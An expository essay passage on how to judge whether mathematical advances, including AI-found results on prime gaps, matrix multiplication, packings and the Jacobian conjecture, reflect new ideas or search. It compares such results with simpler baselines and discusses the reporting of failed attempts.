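The average works out to *θM*/2, where *M* depends on the weights and *θ* depends on what mathematicians know about the primes. They know that for most divisors up to about *x*^*θ*, the primes up to *x* are spread evenly among the remainders. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965 allows any *θ* below 1/2, so *M* has to be more than 4 for the average to exceed 1. With weights of the kind that Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım used, *M* approaches 4 as *k* grows but never reaches it, so tuning those weights could not have been enough.

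Zhang increased *θ* instead. He proved a new theorem about divisors that have no large prime factors, which gave him *θ* = 1/2 + 1/584. An *M* slightly below 4 was then enough, and he could use a list of 3,500,000 shifts that spans less than 70,000,000. The new idea is in the theorem, and Zhang made little effort to get the smallest possible bound from it.

The Polymath project, an open online collaboration, did that work over the following months. Finding narrower lists of 3,500,000 shifts was enough alone to bring the bound below 60 million. Pintz, Bálint Farkas and Szilárd Révész had worked out the best possible weights of the old kind, and with those weights Zhang's theorem needs only 34,429 shifts, which brings the bound below 400,000. These gains are optimization, but the project then improved Zhang's theorem itself, to *θ* = 1/2 + 7/300, which reduced the list to 632 shifts and the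 bound to 4,680. This last improvement is harder to classify because it followed Zhang's plan but took new estimates for the sums in his proof.

James Maynard's bound of 600, in November 2013, came from a different kind of weight. The older weights depended only on the divisors of the product of all *k* numbers, while Maynard's could depend on the divisors of each number separately. This extra freedom makes *M* grow without limit, roughly like the logarithm of *k*. *M* is above 4 at *k* = 105, and the narrowest admissible list of 105 shifts spans 600. Maynard needed only the theorem from 1965, not Zhang's. Terence Tao found the same weights independently at about the same time.

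The new weights also make it possible to prove that, for every *m*, infinitely many groups of *m* primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. With the old weights, *M* stays below 4, so even if *θ* had its largest conceivable value, 1, the average would stay below 2, which is too low to guarantee three primes.

Maynard's number still involved some optimization, because a computer chose the 42 coefficients of the function that defines the weights. A second phase of Polymath improved this calculation, which reduced the list to 54 shifts and the bound to 270. It then added a modest idea, letting the function extend a little beyond the region Maynard had allowed, and this reduced the list to 50 shifts and the bound to 246.

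The size of a gain would have been a bad guide here to whether it came from a new idea. The bound fell from 70,000,000 to 4,680, a factor of about 15,000, mostly through optimization. Maynard's idea reduced it by a factor of less than 8.

### The laser method and its limits

Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices in the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written *ω*, is the smallest power of *n* that is enough to multiply large matrices. It is at least 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method works on large matrices cut into four blocks, and can be repeated to multiply the blocks. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the work by about 7, so *ω* is at most log₂ 7, less than 2.81.

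Baitian Li, a computer scientist at Columbia University, divides the work since then into new frameworks for bounding *ω* and searches for good inputs to them. Strassen used one such framework, the laser method, to obtain a bound of 2.48 in 1986, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024).

The method is easiest to see in Strassen's own example, which Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, works through. Take a number *x*₀ and a list *x*₁ to *x*_*q*, and a second number *y*₀ with its own list. The task is to compute the *q* sums *x*₀*y*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ*y*₀. Done directly, this takes 2*q* multiplications. But consider the product

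(*x*₀ + *λx*ᵢ)(*y*₀ + *λy*ᵢ) = *x*₀*y*₀ + *λ*(*x*₀*y*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ*y*₀) + *λ*²*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

Subtracting *x*₀*y*₀ and dividing by *λ* leaves the sum plus an error that vanishes as *λ* shrinks. So *q* + 1 multiplications give all *q* sums to any desired accuracy, and approximate schemes like this one can be used to bound *ω*.

The trouble is that these sums are not a matrix product. They look like a 1 by 2 matrix times a 2 by *q* matrix, and if they were one, *ω* would be below 2.322. But the index *i* labels a column in *x*₀*y*ᵢ and a row in *x*ᵢ*y*₀, so the two halves do not fit together. Strassen took large powers of the whole computation and discarded parts of it until the remaining pieces no longer interfered. The discarding has a price, which shows up in one factor:

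- without the conflict: 2^*ω* · *q*^*ω* ≤ (*q* + 1)³
- with the laser method: 2² · *q*^*ω* ≤ (*q* + 1)³

The best choice of *q* gives 2.322 in the first line and 2.479 in the second.

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd extended the method and found a better input, a family of tensors now named after them. (A tensor here is a table that records which products of inputs go into which outputs.) They reached a bound of 2.3755 in 1990. For the next 36 years, every improvement came from a finer analysis of the same family. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refined the laser method and lowered the bound from 2.37287 to 2.37286. The step to 2.371177 in August 2026 used numerical optimization and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs. Together, the improvements since 1990 lowered the bound by less than 0.005.

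Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall explained in 2015 why the gains were so small. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online catalog of open problems, they showed that the usual analysis of powers of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor cannot prove a bound below 2.3725, and that a broad generalization of that analysis cannot prove one below about 2.3078.

In 2023, Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou nevertheless got below the 2.3725 limit, with a bound of 2.371866. They had noticed that the usual analysis loses something when it combines pieces of the tensor, and they recovered part of the loss by treating the tensor's three sides differently. The improvement was about 0.001, and it required an idea that no optimization of the earlier analysis could have supplied.

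### The bound of 9/4

OpenAI's three preprints on *ω* belong to its large release of mathematics in October 2026. The first slightly improves the old bound with a more elaborate laser-method analysis. The second proves that *ω* is below 2.258, and the third that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

The second preprint got below the limit of 2.3078. Li attributes this to one result, which he calls the untwisting lemma. It applies when many computations of the same form share a set of variables but each uses them in a different order, as the two halves of Strassen's example do. In the limit of large powers, these computations are worth as much as if the orders agreed. Applying the lemma to Strassen's 1986 tensor, with nothing else changed, lowers the bound from 2.479 to 2.322, which is already better than the best bound from 36 years of work on the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors.

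The proof adds a helper, the multiplication of polynomials with all high powers dropped. The helper takes little computation and provides enough extra room to move the conflicting pieces apart without discarding any. The proof turns 2*q* copies of the tangled computation into *q* copies of the aligned one, and the lost factor of 2 becomes negligible in large powers. The limits on the laser method do not apply, because they cover only ways of selecting pieces from a given tensor, and adding a helper is not one of those ways. Li notes that even with the lemma, a wider limit prevents the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors from giving a bound below 2.16805.

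The third preprint applies the lemma to ordinary polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients takes only *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications: evaluate both at that many points, multiply the values, and recover the product by interpolation. In Li's version of the argument, *v*(*a*, *b*) is the amount of matrix multiplication this computation is worth, on a scale where multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices counts as *n*³. It has three properties:

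- *v*(*a*, 1) = *a*, because multiplying a list by a single number is already a small matrix product.
- *v*(*a*, *b*) is at least the average of *v*(*a*, *b* − 1) and *v*(*a*, *b* + 1). Two products that share a factor can be traded for one slightly shorter product and one slightly longer one.
- *v*(*a*, 3*b* + *a* − 1) is at least 3*v*(*a*, *b*), because one long product contains three short ones.

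The second property means that each time *b* goes up by 1, *v*(*a*, *b*) grows by no more than it did the time before. Going from *b* to 3*b* + *a* − 1 takes 2*b* + *a* − 1 steps and adds at least 2*v*(*a*, *b*), so the first step adds at least 2*v*(*a*, *b*)/(2*b* + *a* − 1). When *b* is close to *a*, this is a fractional increase of about 2/(3*a*). Raising *a* by 1 as well doubles the fraction to about 4/(3*a*), and compounding these increases gives *v*(*a*, *a*) ≥ *a*^(4/3).

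The computation uses 2*a* − 1 multiplications. By the definition of *ω*, that many multiplications have a value of at most (2*a* − 1)^(3/*ω*) on the same scale, so *a*^(4/3) ≤ (2*a* − 1)^(3/*ω*) for every *a*. For large *a* this is possible only if 4/3 ≤ 3/*ω*, so *ω* ≤ 9/4.

None of this gives a programmer a method for multiplying two matrices. OpenAI's own proof uses Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a collection of numerical measures of tensors. Strassen proved that if every measure of one tensor is at least as large as the same measure of another, the first can be converted into the second in the limit, but his theorem does not describe the conversion. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of 38 groups of manuscripts from the release, notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size", so it does not show how large a matrix must be before the method becomes worthwhile.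 Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, has since constructed an explicit algorithm with an exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4, but its hidden constants are enormous.

Part of the argument existed before the release. In May 2026, Josh Alman and Li presented a method they call Strassen calculus in *Asymptotic Rank Speedup Theorems, Revisited*. It takes a fixed list of conversions between tensors and uses the asymptotic spectrum to find the best bound the list can give. Xie considers this the template for OpenAI's argument, which does not cite it, though he grades the argument as new for a bound on *ω*. Li had also conjectured the untwisting lemma that spring. He tried several times to prove it, ran computer experiments and consulted AI models, but did not find a proof.

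Li regards the lemma as the main conceptual advance and the particular bounds as the result of a careful search for tensors to apply it to. He conjectured the lemma himself, so he is not a neutral judge, but the evidence supports him. The lemma alone improves the bound obtained from Strassen's old tensor, while the step from 2.258 to 2.25 came from applying it to different tensors.

In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved that no combination of the proof's present ingredients gives a bound below 9/4, so a better bound will need a new ingredient rather than further tuning. In October they did not know whether 9/4 is the true value of *ω*, which many people had expected to be 2. There may have been progress since then, as the references in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) include a November manuscript titled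 "The exponents for rectangular matrix multiplication are also tight".

### Larger cap sets and one more sphere

A construction is itself the proof of a bound. A cap set, for example, is a collection of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three points lie on a line, with arithmetic done modulo 3. In two dimensions, the largest has 4 of the 9 points. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until 2023, when FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes search programs, found one with 512.

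The 512 points form four groups of 128, defined by simple rules about how many coordinates are nonzero, where they are, and which of them mirror each other. FunSearch also helped improve the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension *n*. The bound has the form *c*^*n* for some constant *c*, and a known product construction turns certain finite sets into values of *c*. While reading a program that built one of these sets, the researchers noticed a symmetry they had not expected. They then searched only among sets with that symmetry and raised *c* from 2.2180 to 2.2202, compared with a best upper limit of about 2.756.

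The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for disks in the plane and 12 for balls in ordinary space. Mikhail Ganzhinov had found an arrangement of 592 in eleven dimensions by looking for highly symmetric configurations. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found one of 593, given as a list of points with very long whole-number coordinates. The list can be checked by comparing distances, but it comes with no rule for producing the points or for choosing what to try in twelve dimensions.

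Daniel Litt doubts that better constructions generally reveal much. He told Epoch AI that the existing record is often the result of a naive weekend search on a laptop, so beating it means "you tried one thing rather than zero things". He thinks this has some value, but finds it hard to say what it demonstrates. His objection is weaker for these two problems, which specialists had studied for decades. It still applies to the step from 592 to 593, in the sense that we learn very little from a gain of one ball about how much room for improvement was left.

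### Three tests, and cases that defeat them

The most informative test is whether the gain beats a proved limit of the old method. Maynard's weights do, because *M* can never reach 4 with the old ones. So do the bounds of 2.371866 and 2.258. Beating a limit shows that something changed, but not how deep the change is. Failing to beat one shows much less. The untwisting lemma applied to Strassen's tensor gives 2.322, which doesn't beat the limit of 2.3078, so someone who checked only that number would miss the main idea of the OpenAI preprints. Most methods also have no proved limit.

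Another test is whether the gain changes a growth rate or only a constant. It works well for Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. For decades, the best arrangements were based on a square grid. The number of pairs they gave was *n* raised to a power that shrinks toward 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. OpenAI reports that one of its models disproved this. The conjecture is about what happens as *n* grows, so no single arrangement of points could have disproved it, however long the search.

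This test fails for matrix multiplication. Every small gain from the laser method changed the exponent, and so the growth rate, even when it came from optimization. The same is true of the better constant *c* for cap sets. Once a framework turns finite objects into growth rates, a search for better objects is enough to change the rate. The test can also fail in the other direction. In 2024 Henry Cohn and Anqi Li raised the record kissing number in seventeen dimensions from 5,346 to 5,730, and improved the records in the next four dimensions too. These are only larger numbers in particular dimensions, but all five came from the idea of changing some of the signs in the known arrangements, which opens up space for more balls.

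It also helps to ask whether more computing time would have given the same gain. For sums of three cubes, it clearly would have. With the usual analysis of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, more computing time can lower the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.3725, but a proof shows that this analysis can't go below that. Where no such limit has been proved, people have to guess or run the simpler search to find out.

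Strassen's discovery that 2 by 2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications contains a new idea, even though the problem is small and finite enough for a modern computer to find a suitable scheme quickly. The scheme alone saves only one multiplication. The insight is that it also works on blocks, so applying it recursively lowers the exponent for matrices of every size. If we judged the discovery only by whether a computer search could find the scheme, it would count as grinding.

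## Comparing the result with what a simpler search would find

The most direct way to learn whether a simpler search would have been enough is to run one. An evaluator picks a simpler method as a baseline and gives it the same problem, the same budget and the same way of checking answers. If the baseline gets equally far, grinding can reach the result, though the original solver may have reached it another way. If the baseline falls short, something steered the original solver away from the candidates that used up the baseline's budget, and the evaluator still has to find out what it was.

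### Euler's sum of powers

Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a direct search to find four fifth powers that add up to 144⁵. *Diversity of EML-type operators* (Odrzywołek, 2026) gives their result as an example of what exhaustive computation can do. There are only about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers from 1 to 143, few enough for a 1960s computer to check.

Fourth powers are much harder. The smallest example is

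95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

and there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ triples of whole numbers below 422,481. The example that Noam Elkies found first adds up to 20,615,673⁴. A program that tried a billion triples a second would need about 46,000 years to go through all the triples below that number.

Elkies sorted the possible solutions into families, each of which forms a curve. Quick tests showed that most of the simplest families contain no solution, so his computer searched only the remaining curves and found a solution on one of them. Points on such a curve can be combined to make new points, so this solution led him to infinitely many. Roger Frye then found the smallest example by a direct search, using restrictions that Elkies had suggested.

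How much work the theory saved depends on which simpler search it is compared with. A programmer who knows no number theory can list every sum of two fourth powers and every difference between two, then look for a number on both lists. For numbers up to 422,481, the lists have about 1.8 × 10¹¹ entries, which a modern server can handle. Litt thinks naive brute force would still be hopeless today, but that depends on whether this method counts as naive.

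### Guidance in bits

A simple formula makes the comparison concrete. It is only an illustration, not an established measure:

guidance in bits = log₂(baseline's expected trials ÷ system's expected trials)

Each bit of guidance halves the search. If blind trial would take 10¹² attempts on average and a system needs 10,000, the search is 10⁸ times shorter, which is about 26.6 bits of guidance. For the smallest sum of fourth powers, searching with the two lists instead of through triples makes the baseline about 70,000 times faster. Measured against the faster baseline, a cleverer method gets credit for about 16 fewer bits, even though the method hasn't changed.

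Often a baseline never succeeds, so the number of trials it needs is unknown. If 1,000 independent trials all fail, the chance of success per trial is probably below 0.3 percent, so the expected number of trials is probably above 330, but it could be 10⁵⁰. Comparing trial counts is also fair only if each trial takes about the same amount of money or computing time. A call to a language model takes far more computing than one multiplication, so comparing total money or computing time is often fairer.

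### The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve loop

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which found the cap set of 512 points and the arrangement of 593 balls, both search for programs. One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The loop works like this:

1. A person writes a checker, which takes a list of centers and radii, rejects it if any circles overlap or stick out, and otherwise adds up the radii. The person also supplies a first program, which may be very poor.
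2. The system picks a few earlier programs, favoring high scores but keeping some variety, and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a new program by changing or combining the old ones.
4. The system runs the new program, scores its output with the checker, and stores the program if it is good enough.
5. The system goes back to the second step, often thousands of times.

FunSearch also divides its programs into separate populations, called islands, so that the whole search doesn't settle too early on one type of solution.

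Many of these programs run their own searches. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that, for one type of problem, AlphaEvolve's programs often checked a few small cases one by one and then ran an optimization procedure. Counting only the language model's attempts therefore leaves out most of the numerical trials.

The search is guided, but the guidance could come from the trained model, the selection of good programs, the optimization routine, or the person who set up the problem. Baselines that each leave out one of these can separate their contributions.

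### What happens without the loop

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, removed the selection by using two baselines that don't favor high-scoring programs during the search. The first samples many programs independently from Gemini 2.5 Pro and keeps the best one. The second works in rounds. In each round, the model is given a random choice of earlier programs that ran without errors and writes a new batch.

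AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the study compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. Each method had $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ends in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's results came out. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Sampling in rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems.

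| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

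In the Heilbronn problem, the solver places points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

The last row is very different from the others. People had already reached 592 balls in eleven dimensions, and no $20 run came near that. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more mathematical help, but nobody outside Google DeepMind can check, because the company has not published the number of iterations, as *EvoX* (2026) notes. So these baselines don't show whether simple sampling could find the 593-ball arrangement.

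Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, pointed out that those baselines did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on any of the problems. They changed repeated sampling so that the system keeps the best program so far and asks the model only for edits to it. With a small open model and 512 edits per round, this method reached 2.635983 on the 26 circles after 14 rounds, or about 7,000 edits, in under five hours. It also slightly beat AlphaEvolve on Erdős's minimum overlap problem. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, it reached only 1.1095, compared with AlphaEvolve's 1.1584.

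Some evidence favors the full loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a naive baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations to match its complete system on the 26-circle problem. With 32 circles, only the complete system beat AlphaEvolve. By the formula above, a factor of two is one bit, so the extra machinery contributed a little more than one bit on the 26-circle problem.

### What happens without the language model

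Repeated sampling still uses a trained model to write every candidate, so it is not brute force. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) removed the model too. They gave two general-purpose optimization programs, SCIP and Xpress, the textbook conditions for packing circles: each circle lies inside the square, and any two centers are at least as far apart as the sum of the two radii. A typical run spent 5,000 seconds improving random starting points and up to 10,000 more on a global search.

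For 32 circles, they reached 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. They had no special method for circles and were surprised that standard tools could still find improvements on such a well-studied problem. They also mention an open-source attempt to replicate AlphaEvolve in which the language model ended up writing a call to a standard local optimizer.

A known method on ordinary hardware is enough to match the circle packing records, so they are good evidence of grinding. This doesn't apply to all of AlphaEvolve's results, because optimization software was built for problems like circle packing, and many mathematical questions can't be written as a short list of inequalities.

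### Guidance that is not insight

If a system beats every baseline by 20 bits, it evidently has some way to narrow the search. But that guidance can come from sources that don't supply an insight, which has to be something people can state and use on other problems.

Part of a search's success can come from the people who set it up. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on the 26-circle packing problem with its usual prompt, which suggests mixing circle sizes and placing some circles at corners and edges. All three runs reached the best known bound. Only one of three did with a prompt that left out these hints. If those rates are representative, the hints tripled the chance of success, a contribution of about 1.6 bits, but three runs per prompt is a very small sample.

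On another problem, about a function and its Fourier transform, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The researchers supplied the idea behind that improvement, and any of the searches could use it.

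Guidance can also come from memory. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a 2026 survey, reports that AI produced a proof for Erdős problem 397, which was supposedly open but turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. If a model has seen an answer, it may need only one attempt where a baseline needs millions, and the formula then gives it a high score for guidance. For the same reason, the low cost of recent reruns is hard to interpret. *FrugalEvo* (2026) brought the 26 circles to 2.635996 for $1.68 using GPT-5.6 models, but these models are newer than AlphaEvolve's packings and may have seen them in training. It also enlarged the radii slightly within the checker's error tolerance, which accounts for at least some of the last digits.

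Researchers often try several prompts, settings or models and report the run that worked. These tuning trials are easy to overlook, but they belong in the system's count. Leaving them out makes the search look better guided than it was.

### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that take *n* complex numbers and compute *n* new ones using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is a polynomial built from the map's partial derivatives. Wherever it is not zero, the map can be undone locally, meaning that nearby points go to different places. If the determinant is never zero, it must be constant, because every nonconstant polynomial is zero somewhere on the complex numbers. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the whole map. This is easy to prove with one variable,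 because a polynomial with a nonzero constant derivative is a straight line.

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three variables on X. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

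*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Other mathematicians had verified the map by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026). Checking it takes only differentiation and arithmetic. It is much less clear how Fable searched, so nobody outside Anthropic can count its trials.

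Two days later, Terence Tao concluded in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip), and all of them have to vanish. The map's three components have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

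His count treats every coefficient as free, but only 16 of the map's 360 coefficients are nonzero, and the map has a symmetry. Tao pointed out the symmetry in a published conversation with ChatGPT, which benn quotes in *Brute intelligence*. If *x* is multiplied by a number *λ*, *y* is divided by *λ* and *z* is divided by *λ*², then each component of the map is only multiplied by a power of *λ*. A search limited to maps of degree up to seven with this symmetry would have 26 coefficients to choose and 36 equations to satisfy. That search is still hard, but it is far smaller, and a program could try many such symmetries in turn.

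### How Tao made the map less surprising

Tao looked for a reason why so many coefficients cancel. He started with a linear polynomial *L* = *as* + *bt* and a quadratic one *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*², whose product is a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as *L*, with the product of the other two as *Q*. So three different pairs give the same cubic, not counting trivial changes such as doubling *L* and halving *Q*.

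Tao removed that trivial freedom by requiring that *a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1. The left side is the resultant of *L* and *Q*, which is zero exactly when they share a root. Since it is 1, they share no root. We can therefore still tell which root came from *L* after a small change in the cubic, so multiplication can be undone locally. These pairs therefore give a map that can be undone locally but not globally, as the counterexample requires.

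The pairs do not yet form ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao kept only the pairs whose product has 1 as its coefficient of *s*²*t*, which means that *ad* + *bc* = 1, so the five numbers now satisfy two equations. If *a* is not zero, the equations determine *d* and *e*, and *b* and *c* are free. If *a* is zero, the equations become *bc* = 1 and *b*²*c* = 1, so *b* and *c* are both 1, and *d* and *e* are free. Either way, two numbers are free for each value of *a*. Tao found polynomial coordinates that join the two cases smoothly, so the pairs he kept do form ordinary three-dimensional space. In those coordinates, multiplication becomes Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes of variable.

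This explanation replaces 1,329 cancellations with a short argument about roots, although Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric reason why that choice of coefficient works. It shows that there is an idea behind the map, but Fable may not have used it, since a solver could also have reached the formula by imposing a symmetry and solving equations.

*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) reaches essentially the same map by another route. It starts from the guess that one component is *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*, which has the same three terms as Alpöge's last component. The paper appeared in September, when a small counterexample was already known to exist, so it doesn't show that the search would have been easy before then. A fair baseline would have to use starting guesses chosen without that knowledge.

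### Is all discovery brute-force search?

Odrzywołek thinks that brute force could have disproved the Jacobian conjecture many years ago if anyone had tried hard enough. He also argues that genuinely new knowledge "is always brute-force search in disguise". He answers the objection that an algorithm is better than trying cases by saying that we can enumerate algorithms too, and keep using a good one once we find it. He thinks explanations usually come after the discovery.

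His own exhaustive search succeeded in finding a single operation, exp(*x*) − ln(*y*), that can be combined with the number 1 to build all the functions on a scientific calculator. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg takes a milder view of the Jacobian case. In remarks that benn quotes, he says he would expect AI to find a concise counterexample that people had missed because searching for it is "a pain".

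Odrzywołek's view resembles Simon's account of discovery as search, and his general claim is similarly hard to test. In practice, the length of the search matters, and enumeration quickly becomes impractical. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and most useful algorithms are longer than that. Odrzywołek's own experience supports this objection, since by his account a decade of mixed random and exhaustive searching produced only results that people already knew in other forms.

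His claim about the Jacobian conjecture is more specific and could be right. The 26 coefficients and 36 equations make it more plausible than it looks from Tao's count. Settling it would take an actual search, with its restrictions fixed in advance and its computing time reported.

### Successes without a count of attempts

Even a well-run comparison on a solved problem has a flaw, because people chose that problem after the system solved it. Suppose a system attempts 700 open problems and has a 2 percent chance of solving each. We should expect about 14 successes, and anywhere from 7 to 21 would be unsurprising. If its developer announces only the successes, they look like the work of a system that tried 14 problems and solved them all.

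Google DeepMind ran a system on 700 Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the procedure as AI screening followed by evaluation by human experts. The experts graded 200 candidate solutions and found only 13, or 6.5 percent, "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). The company reported that its agent Aletheia had autonomously solved four open problems, about 0.6 percent of the 700. A public database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed success rates of one to two percent in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

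The most impressive results usually come without such a count. When OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, it said the tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000. Alberto reports in the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge* that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success. Without knowing how many, a reader can't work out the success rate or the cost of the ten solutions including failed attempts.

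*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes a lecture in which Tao described the problem: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The remedy is to choose the list of problems before anyone runs the system, and to report every attempt.

### Fixed lists of open problems

Epoch AI has published two such lists. FrontierMath: Open Problems, introduced in January 2026, has 50 problems from working mathematicians. A solution is an explicit object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but that a program can check. This excludes most of mathematics, where the answer is a proof. A problem is impossible if the object does not exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems are impossible. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs were not reliable enough.

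FrontierMath Erdős, released in September, requires formal proofs instead. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean without human help. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

Tom Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved none. The weaker models serve as baselines because they had the same tools and limits. GPT-6 Astra therefore had something they lacked, but we can't tell from the score whether it was a better sense of direction, more knowledge or more skill with Lean.

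At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3 percent, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. In total, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures for more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. The researchers made at least two complete or nearly complete attempts on 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, and all 172 of these attempts failed.

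Epoch AI (2026) reports that the number of solved problems on the list had risen to 17 of 68 by late October, including some solved by people and by systems outside its own runs. The number of failed attempts behind those outside solutions is again mostly unknown, but nobody could have chosen the problems after seeing which ones were solved.

Repeated attempts on one problem also help separate luck from a reliable method. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74, about coloring networks, in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. It solved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, in all four. It resolved two other conjectures in only one of three attempts each. After a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contained three. The model's success on these two problems therefore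 did not depend on one lucky find, and mathematicians can compare several arguments when they look for the ideas.

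## Whether the proof explains, and whether new definitions shorten it

In 2026 Daniel Litt described a model that proved a result with ten pages of correct calculation. People later found a conceptual reason why the result holds. The calculation showed that the result was true, but someone who read only that proof would not have known there was a conceptual reason to look for.

In *Daniel Litt*, a podcast episode from September, Li and Litt (2026) say that the models of the time could grind through calculations and combine known techniques, but were weaker at building theories. Litt (2026) points out in *A beginning for mathematics* that proving theorems can't be the whole goal, because a machine could start from the axioms and apply the rules of deduction forever without anyone paying attention to what the theorems mean.

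Philosophers have proposed several definitions of an explanatory proof. Logicians have studied how much shorter a proof becomes when its author can introduce new definitions and lemmas (smaller statements proved first and then used in the main proof). This is easier to measure than whether a proof explains its result.

### A calculation and a reason

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, compares two proofs of a fact that Diophantus noticed. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are both sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65. The same is true of any two such sums, and school algebra is enough to prove it:

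(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Anyone can check this identity by multiplying out both sides, but that doesn't show where *ac* − *bd* and *ad* + *bc* come from.

The other proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1. The conjugate of *a* + *bi* is *a* − *bi*. The same rules of arithmetic apply to *i* and −*i*, so the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. Multiplying a Gaussian integer by its conjugate gives its norm, *a*² + *b*², so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. If two numbers are sums of two squares, each is the norm of a Gaussian integer. Their product is therefore also a norm, and so a sum of two squares.

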